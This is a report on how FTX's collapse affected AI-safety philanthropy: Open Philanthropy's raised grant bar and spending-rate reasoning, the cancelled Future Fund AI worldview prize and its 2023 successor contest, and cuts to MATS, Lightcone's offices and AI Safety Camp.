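On 10 November 2022, the day the Future Fund's team resigned, Open Philanthropy announced that it would raise its bar for longtermist grants. It paused most new longtermist grants while it decided how much to raise the bar. None of the money it directed was invested in FTX, so the collapse did not reduce its budget, but many more projects now needed its funding.

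### Why one funder's failure makes another stricter

Berger and Favaloro (2022), in *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommended Charities in 2022*, describe how a funder that could foresee every possible grant would set its bar. It would rank the grants by value for money and fund them from the best down until the money ran out. The bar would be the value for money of the last grant it funded.

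Suppose there are twenty projects that cost $1 million each. Funder A has $10 million and funder B has $6 million, so together they pay for the best sixteen. If B collapses, A can pay for only the best ten, and the bar rises from the sixteenth-best project to the tenth. If B had been funding four of those ten, A takes on those four, keeps six of its own projects and drops its other four. A spends as much as before, and the four projects it drops are no worse than they were.

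A fall in a funder's wealth would also raise the bar, because the money would run out higher up its list of projects. An increase in the number of good projects would have the same effect. Open Philanthropy cited both. Its capital had shrunk as share prices fell, particularly that of Meta, Facebook's parent company. The longtermist community was growing, and Open Philanthropy's spending on it had been rising.

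Most of the fall in Open Philanthropy's assets happened while the Future Fund was still making grants. Berger and Favaloro reported that by early July 2022, assets had fallen about 40% since the end of 2021. Berger later wrote that they "lost almost half their value" over 2022. They had partly recovered by the time of a 2023 post about global health giving, in which Open Philanthropy said they were down about a third from the end of 2021.

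Meta was only part of the explanation. Karnofsky said in the November announcement that Meta shares were a smaller part of Moskovitz and Tuna's portfolio than some people assumed, and that public estimates of the couple's wealth left out money already in foundations. *Overall Open Philanthropy funding* quotes Moskovitz's reply on Twitter that Bloomberg's estimate was close but missed about $3 billion in foundations. He added that Forbes's estimate was about half of Bloomberg's.

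Open Philanthropy's global health grants offer a rough comparison, because FTX had given little in that field. A global health bar of 1,000 means that each dollar has to do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. The bar was between 1,100 and 1,200 in July 2022, already higher than the year before, and Open Philanthropy raised it to slightly over 2,000 in 2023. It gave three reasons: its assets had fallen, it had found better global health projects, and it planned to spend less on global health than it had expected, partly because it saw more worth funding in catastrophic risks. FTX's failure may have contributed to the third. Still, the comparison suggests that Open Philanthropy would have become stricter about AI grants even if FTX had survived, though probably later and by less.

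### A partial pause

During the pause, Open Philanthropy continued to honour its existing commitments and to fund core grantees whose work would be badly disrupted by a gap. Staff could also approve a new grant if it was urgent and seemed very likely to clear the new bar, especially if it was small. Calls for applications stayed open, but staff stopped evaluating most applications, except emergency ones from FTX grantees. Open Philanthropy expected to ask many applicants to wait about a month, and thought it would probably fund them within three months.

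For longtermist grants, staff had general guidance on which kinds of request to fund generously, which to consider carefully and which to reject. Because the bar had never been a number, raising it meant rewriting that guidance.

The pause ended around the end of December, after about seven weeks, but Karnofsky did not announce this until 30 January 2023. He explained that it had taken some time to write publicly about the change. Applicants who relied on public announcements would have thought the pause lasted more than eleven weeks.

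### Ranking eighteen months of grants

To set the new bar, Open Philanthropy ranked nearly all the longtermist grants it had made in the previous eighteen months. Each team leader ranked their own team's grants, using rough impact estimates and intuition. Karnofsky then merged the lists, mostly deferring to the team leaders. He also added FTX-linked grants, without which the list would have understated the competition for Open Philanthropy's money.

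The basic rule was to rank one grant above another if Open Philanthropy would choose it when it could make only one of the two. Taken literally, this favours large grants. Suppose a $5 million grant does 10 units of good per dollar and a $50,000 grant does 11. A funder that could make only one would choose the larger, because it would expect to do much less good per dollar with the $4.95 million left over if it chose the smaller. Karnofsky later decided that good done per dollar was the better test, and suspected that most of the rankers had used it anyway.

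Staff sometimes split a grant into parts when ranking it. The first $1 million for a project might rank far above the next $1 million, because the first would fund the project's most valuable work. A group could therefore clear the new bar and still receive a smaller grant than before.

Staff then sorted the list into tiers, with the best grants in tier 1. They worked out how much Open Philanthropy would have spent if it had funded only tiers 1 and 2, then tiers 1 to 3, and so on. They decided to fund everything in tier 4 or better. They would also fund a tier-5 grant if it did not take too long to investigate and staff recognised that Open Philanthropy might later stop funding that tier. When a new proposal arrived, a grantmaker could fund it if it looked at least as good value as the weakest tier-4 grant she knew.

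### How much to spend each year

Open Philanthropy also needed to know how much it could afford to spend, because a ranking alone could not determine where to set the cutoff. Moskovitz and Tuna plan to give away nearly all their wealth within their lifetimes, so staff estimated the annual spending that would use up the longtermist share of the money in 20 to 50 years.

If money earns a real return of *r* a year (the return after inflation), a fixed annual sum will exhaust it in *n* years when that sum is the following share of the starting capital:

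*r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)

At a return of 5%, this comes to 0.05 ÷ 0.623, or about 8%, for 20 years, and 0.05 ÷ 0.913, or about 5.5%, for 50 years. A fund that spends slightly less than 5% never runs out. For a fund that starts with $1 billion, the balances would be:

| Balance after | Spending $80M a year | Spending $55M a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $970M | $995M |
| 10 years | $623M | $937M |
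| 20 years | $8M | $835M |
| 50 years | nothing | nothing |

The fund that spends $55 million lasts so much longer because investment returns cover nearly all of its spending. In the first year, it earns $50 million, so its capital falls by only $5 million, while the other fund's capital falls by $30 million.

Karnofsky thought the difference in annual spending between the two horizons was not huge, which is debatable, since $80 million is about 45% more than $55 million. His assumption about longtermist work's share of all Open Philanthropy's money mattered more. He planned on a share between 30% and 50%, and a 50% share would allow two thirds more spending each year than a 30% share. Longtermist grants had received about 30% until then, and the organisation was reconsidering the split.

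He chose a cautious bar. He wrote that spending could roughly double before it reached the 20-year pace of 8% a year. That implies spending of about 4%, less than the 5% return in his example, so the capital would have grown in an average year.

### What cleared the new bar

About 40% of Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants from the previous eighteen months, by value, were in tier 4 or better and would have qualified. Tier 5 grants might also have qualified, and including all of them would raise the share to about 70%. Karnofsky suggested 55% as a point estimate. These percentages exclude the FTX-linked grants. He did not publish the sums behind them, but the forum user Haydn Belfield found 142 longtermist grants from the period in Open Philanthropy's public records, worth about $235 million in total.

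| Past longtermist grants | Share by value | Amount, on Belfield's count |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 4 or better | 40% | $94M |
| Point estimate for the new bar | 55% | $129M |
| Tier 5 or better | 70% | $165M |
| All | 100% | $235M |

Belfield asked whether a new project would now have to be better than the average recent grant. That is about right, because if 55% of the money would have qualified, the bar was slightly below the midpoint of the ranking by value.

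The percentages are less helpful for judging an individual applicant's chances, because a few grants made up much of the money. The largest, $38.9 million for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, was about 17% of Belfield's total. The ten largest came to $129 million, the same as the point estimate. So if 55% of the money met the new bar, that could have been only ten of the 142 grants, or about 135 if the largest ones had missed it. One reader asked for separate figures for individuals and organisations, but Karnofsky does not seem to have published any.

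Karnofsky expected longtermist spending to be flat or up in the coming years, because so many more good projects now had no other funder. The 55% therefore does not imply a 45% cut in spending, just as funder A in the earlier example dropped four of its ten projects without spending less. By Belfield's count, Open Philanthropy had been giving about $157 million a year. If it renewed 55% of that, it would need about $70 million of other grants a year to keep its spending steady. The Future Fund had committed $160 million in about six months, so projects like those it had supported could have filled the gap even if most of them failed the new bar.

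When a reader asked whether to expect a wave of existing projects losing their support, Karnofsky answered that he expected more discontinuations than usual, but that Open Philanthropy generally tried to give organisations time to plan. He also encouraged people to apply if in doubt, because strong applicants sometimes underestimated their chances.

### Unpublished tiers and rough judgement

Outsiders could not see which grants were in which tier. Karnofsky explained that he could give little public detail because the bar was defined by comparison with specific grants. A forum user called weeatquince, who was familiar with the charity incubator Charity Entrepreneurship, wanted the full list published. Weeatquince argued that global health funders were open about which charities cleared their bar, so people starting new ones knew what they had to beat. Longtermist founders lacked this information,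 and some were reluctant to begin. A public list would also help other donors find gaps. Weeatquince had recently criticised the Long-Term Future Fund for neglecting policy work, and other funders had begun to look at the area, which was possible only because the fund publishes its grants and its assessments of them.

Another user, Aleks_K, replied that readers would treat a grant's tier as a verdict on the whole organisation, even though one organisation could have activities in several tiers. Aleks_K added that readers would see only a small part of the information behind each decision. A third user, Jason, suspected that staff had taken the most care over grants near the likely bar, and suggested assuming that each published tier could be off by one in either direction.

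Peter Wildeford of Rethink Priorities and Oliver Habryka of Lightcone said they would be happy for Open Philanthropy to publish their organisations' tiers, even bad ones. Jonas Vollmer made the same offer for the Atlas Fellowship but later retracted his comment, saying he didn't trust the wider community to interpret the tiers correctly. Belfield estimated that 100 to 120 grantees would have to be asked for permission, and that many would want to dispute their rank first.

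These are fair reasons not to publish the list, but they do not explain why Open Philanthropy could not tell each grantee its tier privately. Wildeford understood that grantees had not learned their tiers. A director whose last grant was in tier 5 had good reason to start looking for other donors, and one in tier 2 could have hired with more confidence.

The ranking also depended heavily on intuition. Karnofsky wrote that, in principle, a funder should estimate how much good each grant would do per dollar, estimate the same for future grants, and fund everything better than the worst grant it would otherwise ever make. He had tried this and had seen others try, but he had never trusted the results enough to override his less formal judgement. Doing it well would take far more time, and he thought staff should spend that time finding and assessing grants instead.

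As a result, nobody could say how much better a grant now had to be. When Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, asked whether the typical borderline grant was now two or three times as valuable as before, Karnofsky had no good answer. Staff had ranked the grants because they found it difficult to quantify their value.

A more serious weakness is that the team leaders were judging their own past decisions. A leader who overrated the whole team's work could have pushed all of its grants too high in the merged list without changing their order within the team's own list. Karnofsky was the main check on this. Numerical estimates would not necessarily have solved the problem. Even in global health, where Open Philanthropy had a numerical bar, it warned in its 2023 post against taking small differences between estimates literally and said it expected to make some grants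 that its own leaders thought were below the bar.

### Whether 20 years was too slow

Many applicants for AI safety grants thought that extremely powerful AI might arrive well within 20 years. One reader, Bogdan Ionut Cirstea, asked why Open Philanthropy was not considering spending at least its AI money within five to ten years. By the same formula, using up the money in ten years would mean spending about 13% of the initial capital a year, or about 23% a year to use it up in five.

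Some research supported him. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled a single funder who controls all the money for AI risk. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Each year, the funder spends some money on safety research and some on gaining influence over how companies develop AI, and invests the rest. They calculated which spending plan gave the best chance of AGI turning out well. They estimated that actual spending was at most 3% of capital a year, and tentatively concluded that funders should spend at least 5%, and as much as 35% if AGI was likely by about 2030 and the safety problem was hard.

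They published this less than three weeks before FTX went bankrupt, and assumed that funders' capital was growing by 20% a year. With slower growth, the best spending rate was lower, though still above funders' actual rate. It was also much lower for a funder with less money, because small efforts had little chance of success in the model and a poorer funder did better to save until it could afford a big one. The collapse of FTX therefore weakened the case for their highest rates.

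*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* gave a rival model in which the best rate was no more than 5% a year even if AGI was coming soon, but acknowledged that the model was not correct.

Karnofsky replied to Cirstea in March 2023 that he wanted to keep money for a "crunch time" shortly before transformative AI arrived, when funders would have a much clearer idea of what to do. He added that even a 10% to 25% chance that AI would take longer was some reason not to spend everything quickly. He accepted that faster spending would make sense if there were enough good grants below the bar, but he had looked down the ranking and did not think there were.

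Cook agreed with Karnofsky about crunch time. But when Cook and Corlouer added a final warning period to their model, the best spending rate before that period rose, so wanting a reserve does not by itself justify spending only about 4% a year. Karnofsky's argument depended more on his low opinion of the grants just below the bar, an opinion outsiders could not check.

### Whether to spend more during a shortage

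Jakob proposed that Open Philanthropy temporarily spend more than usual. The case for doing so depends on how much money Open Philanthropy expects other donors to contribute later.

Suppose a funder has $20 million to spend over two years. Each year brings twenty new projects that cost $1 million each, and the best does 20 units of good, the next 19, and so on down to 1. The funder is alone in the first year but expects another donor to bring $10 million in the second. If it spends $10 million each year, it funds projects worth 11 units or more in the first year, and the two donors together fund all twenty in the second. If it moves $5 million from the second year to the first, projects worth 6 units or more are funded in both years. This adds first-year projects worth 40 units in total and loses second-year projects worth 15, for a net gain of 25 units.

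If the new donor never arrives, the funder has only $5 million left for the second year. It still gains the 40 units but gives up projects worth 15, 14, 13, 12 and 11, a total of 65, for a net loss of 25 units. With these figures, and ignoring investment returns, spending early is a good bet only if the new donor is more likely than not to appear.

Contrary to this argument's premise, Karnofsky assumed that good projects would multiply faster than the available capital over the next few years, which would make money scarcer and was a reason to save. He hoped that other funders would eventually arrive, but on a timescale of about 20 years. In November 2022, after the movement's biggest new donor was accused of fraud, it would have been hard to put the chance of a replacement above one half.

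Open Philanthropy would also have struggled to spend much more money well. *Overall Open Philanthropy funding* expressed doubt that its staff could evaluate another $100 million of grants a year. Ajeya Cotra, its only specialist in technical AI safety grants, was already busy with FTX's former grantees.

Another way to respond to the shortage was to move money from other causes. The forum user Will Aldred suggested that Open Philanthropy shift some of its global health budget to longtermist work, since FTX's failure had changed the balance between the two. Another user, Jonathan Paulson, asked whether it had moved money the other way when FTX started giving, and a third, Tyler Johnston, found no sign of this in the grants database. Open Philanthropy announced no immediate change. By late 2023, however, it expected to spend less on global health than planned, and it cut its support for charities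 recommended by the research group GiveWell from $350 million in 2022 to $100 million a year.

The funder later used much the same argument as Jakob. In *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), Coefficient Giving explained that it was halving its global health bar, from about 2,000 to about 1,000, mainly because it expected much more money from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation and from other donors. It wanted to save more lives before those donors arrived and made each additional life more expensive to save. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it added that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money is worth more to them now than in two years. That would have been equally true in 2022. The forecast of future funding had changed, but even in 2026 Coefficient Giving warned that much of the expected money depended on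 extremely volatile assets and might never arrive.

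## The cancelled AI worldview prize and the contest that followed

On 23 September 2022, seven weeks before FTX went bankrupt, the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could change its mind about AI. Beckstead explained that the fund's interest in AI depended on a few very difficult judgements, which he thought other people had not examined closely enough. He wrote that the AI work might be "a misguided sideshow", that the fund might need to concentrate on AI even more, or that it might be working on the wrong parts of the problem. The answer could change where the fund gave hundreds of millions of dollars. The fund also wanted to test prizes as a way to give away money on a large scale.

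### What the Future Fund would pay for

The competition had three questions. Beckstead answered each with the odds at which he would bet, and offered large prizes for essays that moved those odds far enough.

| Question | Beckstead's answer | Worth $500,000 | Worth $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, will humans lose control of it and go extinct or lose most of their future potential? | 15% | Down to 7% or up to 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
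| Will AGI arrive by 1 January 2043? | 20% | Down to 10% or up to 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| Will AGI arrive by 1 January 2100? | 60% | Down to 30% | No prize |

For this purpose, AGI roughly meant programs that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less.

The fund also offered smaller prizes of $200,000 for an essay good enough to become the standard reference on one of the questions and $200,000 for a standard critique of Beckstead's position. It guaranteed only $50,000 for each of the three most useful essays and $15,000 for each of at least three more, a total of $195,000. If entrants had moved all three probabilities far enough to win the top prizes, those prizes alone would have cost $3.5 million.

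The fund's own team would judge the essays. As a check, a panel of superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting events) would look for entries the team had wrongly passed over, and could get them a prize.

Beckstead asked readers why the competition might fail, and many replied. Habryka, commenting on the Future Fund's announcement, said he had begun an essay arguing that the risk was higher, but could not tell which of Beckstead's doubts he needed to address. Linch Zhang thought three months was long enough to write up an existing argument but too short to develop a new one. Another reader objected that unknown writers had little reason to enter because the fund did not promise to read every entry.

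The forecaster Nuño Sempere disliked the thresholds because two essays might together move Beckstead from 15% to 7% when neither could do it alone. In that case, it was unclear who would get paid. Writers also had a reason to leave out evidence against their conclusions. He suggested paying for every shift in proportion to its size.

Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that large shifts in a funder's beliefs are worth disproportionately more than small ones. Suppose a funder thinks AGI is equally likely to come soon or late, so it splits its money equally between projects that help in each case. If an essay raises the funder's probability for one case to 51%, the funder moves 1% of its money, and each dollar moved does about 1% more good than before. If an essay raises that probability to 60%, the funder moves 10% of its money, and each dollar moved does about 10% more good. The second essay is worth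 about a hundred times as much as the first, although it changed the probability only ten times as much. This is a good argument for large prizes, but it doesn't solve Sempere's problem of essays that cross a threshold only in combination.

### What entrants did after the collapse

Entries were due on 23 December, six weeks after the bankruptcy, but the fund's team had resigned and nobody was left to judge them. Beckstead, writing in a personal capacity, added a note to the announcement saying it was "very unlikely that these prizes will be paid out". There is no sign that the fund ever chose a winner or paid a prize. The prize money was probably not part of the $90 million in unpaid commitments, because the fund had not yet promised it to any particular person.

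EA Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* (2022), a list of posts tagged for the competition, includes about 15 essays from before the bankruptcy. Other writers were still working on theirs. In *Will AI Worldview Prize Funding Be Replaced?*, Arel (2022) wrote that he had spent a couple of weeks on research and had planned to spend five more. He asked whether another funder might step in, so that he could decide whether to continue. Geoffrey Miller, who was also drafting an essay, suggested a replacement contest with 13 prizes totaling $1 million, the smallest of them $50,000. Miller had always thought it very unlikely that anyone would win the original $1.5 million prizes.

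On the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, David Johnston posted his unfinished notes as *How likely are malign priors over objectives?*, explaining that he presumed the competition was off and could not justify spending more time on them. Five days later, Marius Hobbhahn published his essay anyway, as *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*. It revised Ajeya Cotra's well-known forecast of when the computing power for transformative AI would be available, moving the median date from about 2052 to about 2036. Hobbhahn later decided that even 2036 was too late.

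On 21 November, ten days after the bankruptcy, *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2022) promised a new contest with less prize money and different judges. Schukraft did not want the work people had already done to go to waste. In early December, he confirmed that essays published since the Future Fund's announcement would be eligible, so entrants did not need to hold them back.

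### Open Philanthropy's contest

The new contest opened in March 2023 and closed on 31 May. It kept two of the three questions, about the probability of AGI by 2043 and the probability of catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070 (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023, *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). It offered two prizes each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000, or $225,000 in total.

| | Future Fund | Open Philanthropy |
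|---|---|---|
| Largest prize | $1.5 million | $50,000 |
| Guaranteed total | $195,000 | $225,000 |
| Possible total | More than $3.5 million | $225,000, unless it chose to add prizes |
| Judges | The fund's team, with superforecasters as a check | An anonymous panel of staff and contractors |
| Main test | How far an essay moved Beckstead's probabilities | How much an essay informed the judges' thinking |

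So Open Philanthropy guaranteed slightly more money than the Future Fund had. What entrants lost was the chance of a very large prize.

Under Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Official Rules*, an essay could now win without changing anyone's probability estimates. Two thirds of the score depended on whether an essay raised considerations that changed a judge's beliefs, and one third on whether it clarified the concepts involved. At least one judge would look at every entry, which addressed one of the complaints about the first competition.

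The Future Fund's thresholds would have been hard to apply to this panel. The judges' probabilities for AGI by 2043 already ranged from about 10% to about 45%, the two points at which the Future Fund would have paid $500,000. Their probabilities for catastrophe ranged from about 5% to about 50%. An essay that moved one judge to 10% might only have moved that judge to an estimate a colleague already held.

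The philosopher David Thorstad wanted judges from outside Open Philanthropy. He argued that groups of like-minded people tend to confirm what they already believe, and that a foundation offering a scientific prize would normally fill most of the panel with outside experts. A forum user called Larks replied that the contest's purpose was to inform Open Philanthropy, which was the best judge of what it had found informative. Schukraft said he shared the worry about groupthink. Open Philanthropy had considered outside judges but decided they would find it harder to represent its point of view.

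Larks was right about the contest's stated purpose, but a writer who thought Open Philanthropy was badly wrong about AI now had to persuade its staff. The Future Fund's design had dealt with this problem only through its superforecasters, an independent panel that writers could appeal to, and the new contest had no equivalent.

### The winning essays

*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reported 135 submissions and named the six winners at the end of September, ten months after FTX's bankruptcy.

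| Prize | Author | Essay |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | *AGI and the EMH* |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* |
| $37,500 | David Wheaton | *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* |
| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* |
| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* |
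| $25,000 | Alex Bates | *'Dissolving' AI Risk* |

At least two of these essays originated in the cancelled competition. Bates had posted his as an entry in October 2022, and Freitas-Groff had mentioned the idea for his in a comment on the day the Future Fund announced its prizes.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish looked for evidence about AGI in interest rates. If people expect to be much richer soon, they have less reason to save, and the same is true if they expect to be dead. Either way, less money is available to lend, and interest rates should rise. A standard formula in economics puts the real interest rate at

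*r* = *ρ* + *σg*

where *ρ* is how heavily people discount the future, including their chance of dying, *g* is economic growth, and *σ* is how much they want to even out their spending over time. With *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% a year, which advanced AI might bring, gives 31%. At the end of 2022, the actual 30-year rate in the United States was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong. If markets were wrong, philanthropists could borrow cheaply and spend the money on AI safety at once.

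Many readers were surprised that this essay won. Some thought it obvious that markets were not expecting AGI, and others saw little reason to trust markets on the subject. Matthew Barnett questioned whether expecting AGI would raise interest rates, because it might make investors keener to save and so push rates down. Investors who expect AGI soon also have little reason to bet on it, since by the time the bet pays off they will be either dead or so rich that the winnings hardly matter. This makes low rates weaker evidence that AGI is distant. The essay used interest rates from the end of December 2022, so in that form it would have missed the Future Fund's deadline, which supports Zhang's complaint about the three months.

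Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* started from a model in which a catastrophe requires every one of several steps to happen. He surveyed 42 people about the steps. They also estimated the overall risk directly, at 23% on average, but his headline figure was 1.6%.

Such a gap can arise if, for example, catastrophe requires two steps, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. The overall risk is then equally likely to be 81%, 9%, 9% or 1%. The ordinary average is 25%, but in three cases out of four the risk is below 10%. Bates therefore argued that we probably live in a low-risk world, and that funders should spend more on finding out whether we do. For his headline figure he instead used the geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 13% in this example.

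Zach Stein-Perlman thought Bates should have used the ordinary average, which came to 9.7%. In the example, at least, the ordinary average is the right figure for someone who doesn't know which of the four cases is true. Jaime Sevilla defended the geometric mean but thought Bates was wrong to treat the model's steps as independent.

Under the Future Fund's rules, Bates would have been due $1.5 million, sixty times what he eventually won, if he had persuaded Beckstead that the risk was 1.6%. With a figure of 9.7%, he would not have won even the $500,000 prize.

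### Whether the judges changed their minds

When a reader asked how the contest had affected Open Philanthropy's views, Schukraft answered that he would not interpret the winning entries as "collectively moving our views a ton". He stressed that Open Philanthropy's staff disagreed with one another. The winners were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges were, which he thought unsurprising in a contest for the best challenges to the organisation's views. The judges had sometimes liked a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected.

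Another reader asked whether any entry had changed a particular judge's estimate. Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published an answer. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected much of the effort to be wasted, because readers could not tell which of the winners' points the judges had found useful and which they had dismissed.

Open Philanthropy thought the best recent challenge to its views on AI had come from outside the contest. It gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament on existential risks that had finished in October 2022. It had already recommended $6.3 million for the institute's future research, 28 times the contest's total prize money.

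### What was lost

Entrants' financial loss depends on how likely the Future Fund was to award its big prizes. If Miller was right about the $1.5 million prizes, and nobody had won the others above $50,000 either, entrants as a group may have lost nothing, though individuals could have. The Future Fund had planned up to 13 of its smaller prizes and Open Philanthropy had only six, so a writer who would have come seventh in the first contest could have earned $15,000 but got nothing in the second.

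The second deadline came a little over five months after the first. Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023), a grant record from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, lists an award date of August 2023, so the winners waited at least until then. The delay helped people who were still writing but hurt anyone who had finished in October and needed the money.

Some work probably disappeared, as Johnston's essay did. A part-time AI safety researcher who posts as porby said he would almost certainly not have written his entry without a prize or some other payment, and that he had taken the time from his other business. Stein-Perlman doubted that such contests added much good work overall. Porby's account is one good counterexample, but a contest could also draw people away from more useful research.

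The biggest loss was the link between an essay and a funder's budget. The Future Fund had said in advance which changes of mind would alter its spending, and offered large sums to anyone who could produce one. By November, it was no longer making grants. Open Philanthropy still had a budget and was reconsidering how much of it should go to longtermist work, so a persuasive essay could have mattered a great deal. But it did not commit to changing any grants if the judges changed their minds. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* later doubted that Open Philanthropy's published forecasts had much effect on its grants for technical research.

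## Cuts to training, offices and small grants in 2023

Several field-building programmes closed or shrank in 2023. Lightcone shut its shared offices in Berkeley in March. AI Safety Support, which helped newcomers to the field, stopped in July, and the Atlas Fellowship, a summer programme for teenagers, ended in November. The people who ran the programmes often gave reasons other than FTX's collapse.

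### Why field-building was exposed

Training programmes take much longer to judge than research papers because their main results are participants' careers. MATS, which pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors, thought it could not properly assess those careers until three to twelve months after a cohort finished. In the meantime it relied on surveys, which can be hard to interpret. When MATS asked participants how much money they would accept in place of its research coaching, the median answer was $750, but the average was $3,705, raised by one participant who answered $40,000 and confirmed that it was not a typo.

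Credit for a success is also hard to divide. MATS lists Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the safety research group Apollo Research, as a notable member of its third cohort. AI Safety Camp, a cheaper online programme, counts him as an alumnus too, but he might have founded Apollo without either programme.

Many programmes had also grown quickly in 2022. The Atlas Fellowship offered about 100 students $50,000 each before it had run its first full summer (*High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship*, 2022). Programmes like this often raised money for one year or one cohort at a time. A research group that received a two-year grant in autumn 2022 might not have had to meet Open Philanthropy's higher bar until 2024, but a programme that ran twice a year had to meet it within months. Funders could also cut a future cohort without making anyone redundant, because it had no participants yet.

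### What happened to MATS

MATS's third cohort met online for six weeks in the winter of 2022–23 and then spent two months in Berkeley. Open Philanthropy supported it with $2,047,268 through BERI, a charity that supports university researchers. Three more grants, worth $1,538,000, went through an Australian charity called AI Safety Support. Open Philanthropy dated this support to November 2022, the same month it paused most new longtermist grants.

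For the fourth cohort, in summer 2023, Open Philanthropy gave BERI $428,942, and Open Philanthropy's grants through the Australian charity came to $1,240,840.

| | Third cohort | Fourth cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy grants through the two charities | $3,585,268 | $1,669,782 |
| Participants | 58 | 60 |
| Mentors | 17 | 15 |
| Grants per participant | $61,800 | $27,800 |

The grants fell by 53%, but the cohort was slightly larger. Total support may have fallen by more than that, because Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* (2023) records another $245,000 for an extension of the third cohort in London.

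On its fundraising page on Manifund, a site where donors can fund individual projects, MATS put the cost of one place at about $35,000, not counting staff time. At that price, the third cohort's 58 places would have cost about $2 million, leaving more than $1.5 million of Open Philanthropy's money for staff and other costs. MATS may have carried some of it over to the summer. The fourth cohort's 60 places would have cost $2.1 million before staff pay, about $430,000 more than Open Philanthropy gave for it. So MATS must have had other donors or savings, or spent less than usual on each person. It generally applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund as well.

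MATS limited the number of participants in summer 2023 because it was short of money. It divided the places among mentors based on where it thought an additional scholar would do the most good, so a new mentor's first scholar could be worth more than an experienced mentor's eighth. But MATS considered mentors' time its main constraint, and one mentor accepted nobody because no applicant was good enough.

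FTX may have contributed indirectly, since its collapse was one reason Open Philanthropy raised its bar. But Open Philanthropy's grant records do not explain why the fourth cohort got less, and the third cohort's grants were unusually large. In April 2022, Open Philanthropy gave MATS $1,008,127 for the second cohort. The summer 2023 grants were about two thirds larger than that. It is fairer to say that a shortage of money kept MATS from growing than that FTX's collapse made it shrink.

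The shortage continued into the next winter. MATS had enough money for about 50 participants and wanted to add 10 to 15 more at $21,000 each, which was less than its usual cost per participant, presumably because some costs are fixed. Donors on Manifund gave about $190,000, which paid for the equivalent of 8.5 more places at an actual cost of $22,400 each.

### Why Lightcone closed its offices

The Lightcone offices opened in August 2021 as a shared workspace for people working on AI risk and related causes. Lightcone estimated that 500 to 600 people used them, including guests. The organisations FAR, AI Impacts and Encultured had their main offices there. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, which reproduces messages that Lightcone's leaders sent to the offices' users in January 2023, puts the monthly costs at $70,000 for rent, $35,000 for food and drink, and about $5,000 for contractors.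 That is about $1.3 million a year, excluding staff time. The rent was about 50% higher than necessary because Lightcone had started in a WeWork and wanted to be able to leave at short notice.

Oliver Habryka said the offices closed because he no longer trusted the community they served. He had seen the offices as a way to speed up a movement that was roughly on track to solve important problems. Over the previous year he had come to doubt this, "with a substantial boost by the FTX collapse", and he now thought helping the movement grow might be harmful. In October 2022, before FTX failed, he had written a long list of worries, including that talking about the dangers of AGI had made people keener to build it.

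His colleague had more practical objections. Running two sites took up staff time, and an office was a long commitment and hard to experiment with. He also thought the people working there had invested little in one another.

FTX was one of the stated reasons for the closure because it had damaged Habryka's trust, not because of the money. Money may still have been a factor, since the closure saved more than $1 million a year and Habryka later wrote that funding had been "quite tight" since FTX's collapse. However, Longterm Wiki's *Lightcone Infrastructure* lists $4.5 million from Open Philanthropy in September 2022, spread over two years, for work that included the offices. If that record is accurate (it failed the site's own source check), Lightcone had recently secured support for the offices when it closed them. Lightcone had also planned to move the office to its new campus at the Rose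 Garden Inn, but chose to make a clean break instead.

Later in 2023, Open Philanthropy (2023) gave Lightcone $2.96 million over two years. Most of it was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects. The other $370,000 was an "exit grant" for Lightcone's remaining work, so Open Philanthropy was withdrawing from some of Lightcone's work. The exit grant came after Lightcone had shut its offices, or at least decided to, so it can't have been the original cause of the closure.

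Lightcone gave users about two months' notice of the closure and chose 24 March as the last day partly to avoid disrupting MATS. Tenants who wanted to stay could ask to rent their rooms directly from WeWork, for $1,000 to $6,000 a month. Lightcone later opened a campus, now called Lighthaven, which charges for most things and has only 10 to 20 permanent residents, including Lightcone's own team, compared with the more than 100 people who had long-term access to the old offices.

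### AI Safety Camp

The collapse of FTX hurt AI Safety Camp much more directly. The camp puts newcomers into teams that work part-time on a research project, usually online, and 251 people took part in its first five years. Some of the grants it had received came from FTX money, so after the collapse the camp set aside $255,000 in case the bankruptcy estate asked for it back.

In June 2023, the camp froze a year's salary for three staff. It had budgeted $7,000 a month for each person, or $252,000 for the year. That is almost exactly the amount it had set aside, so the two figures probably describe the same money. The camp's operations coordinator had to leave, and its two other organisers, Linda Linsefors and Remmelt Ellen, ran the next edition as volunteers. The camp still had $99,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but it was earmarked for participants' stipends.

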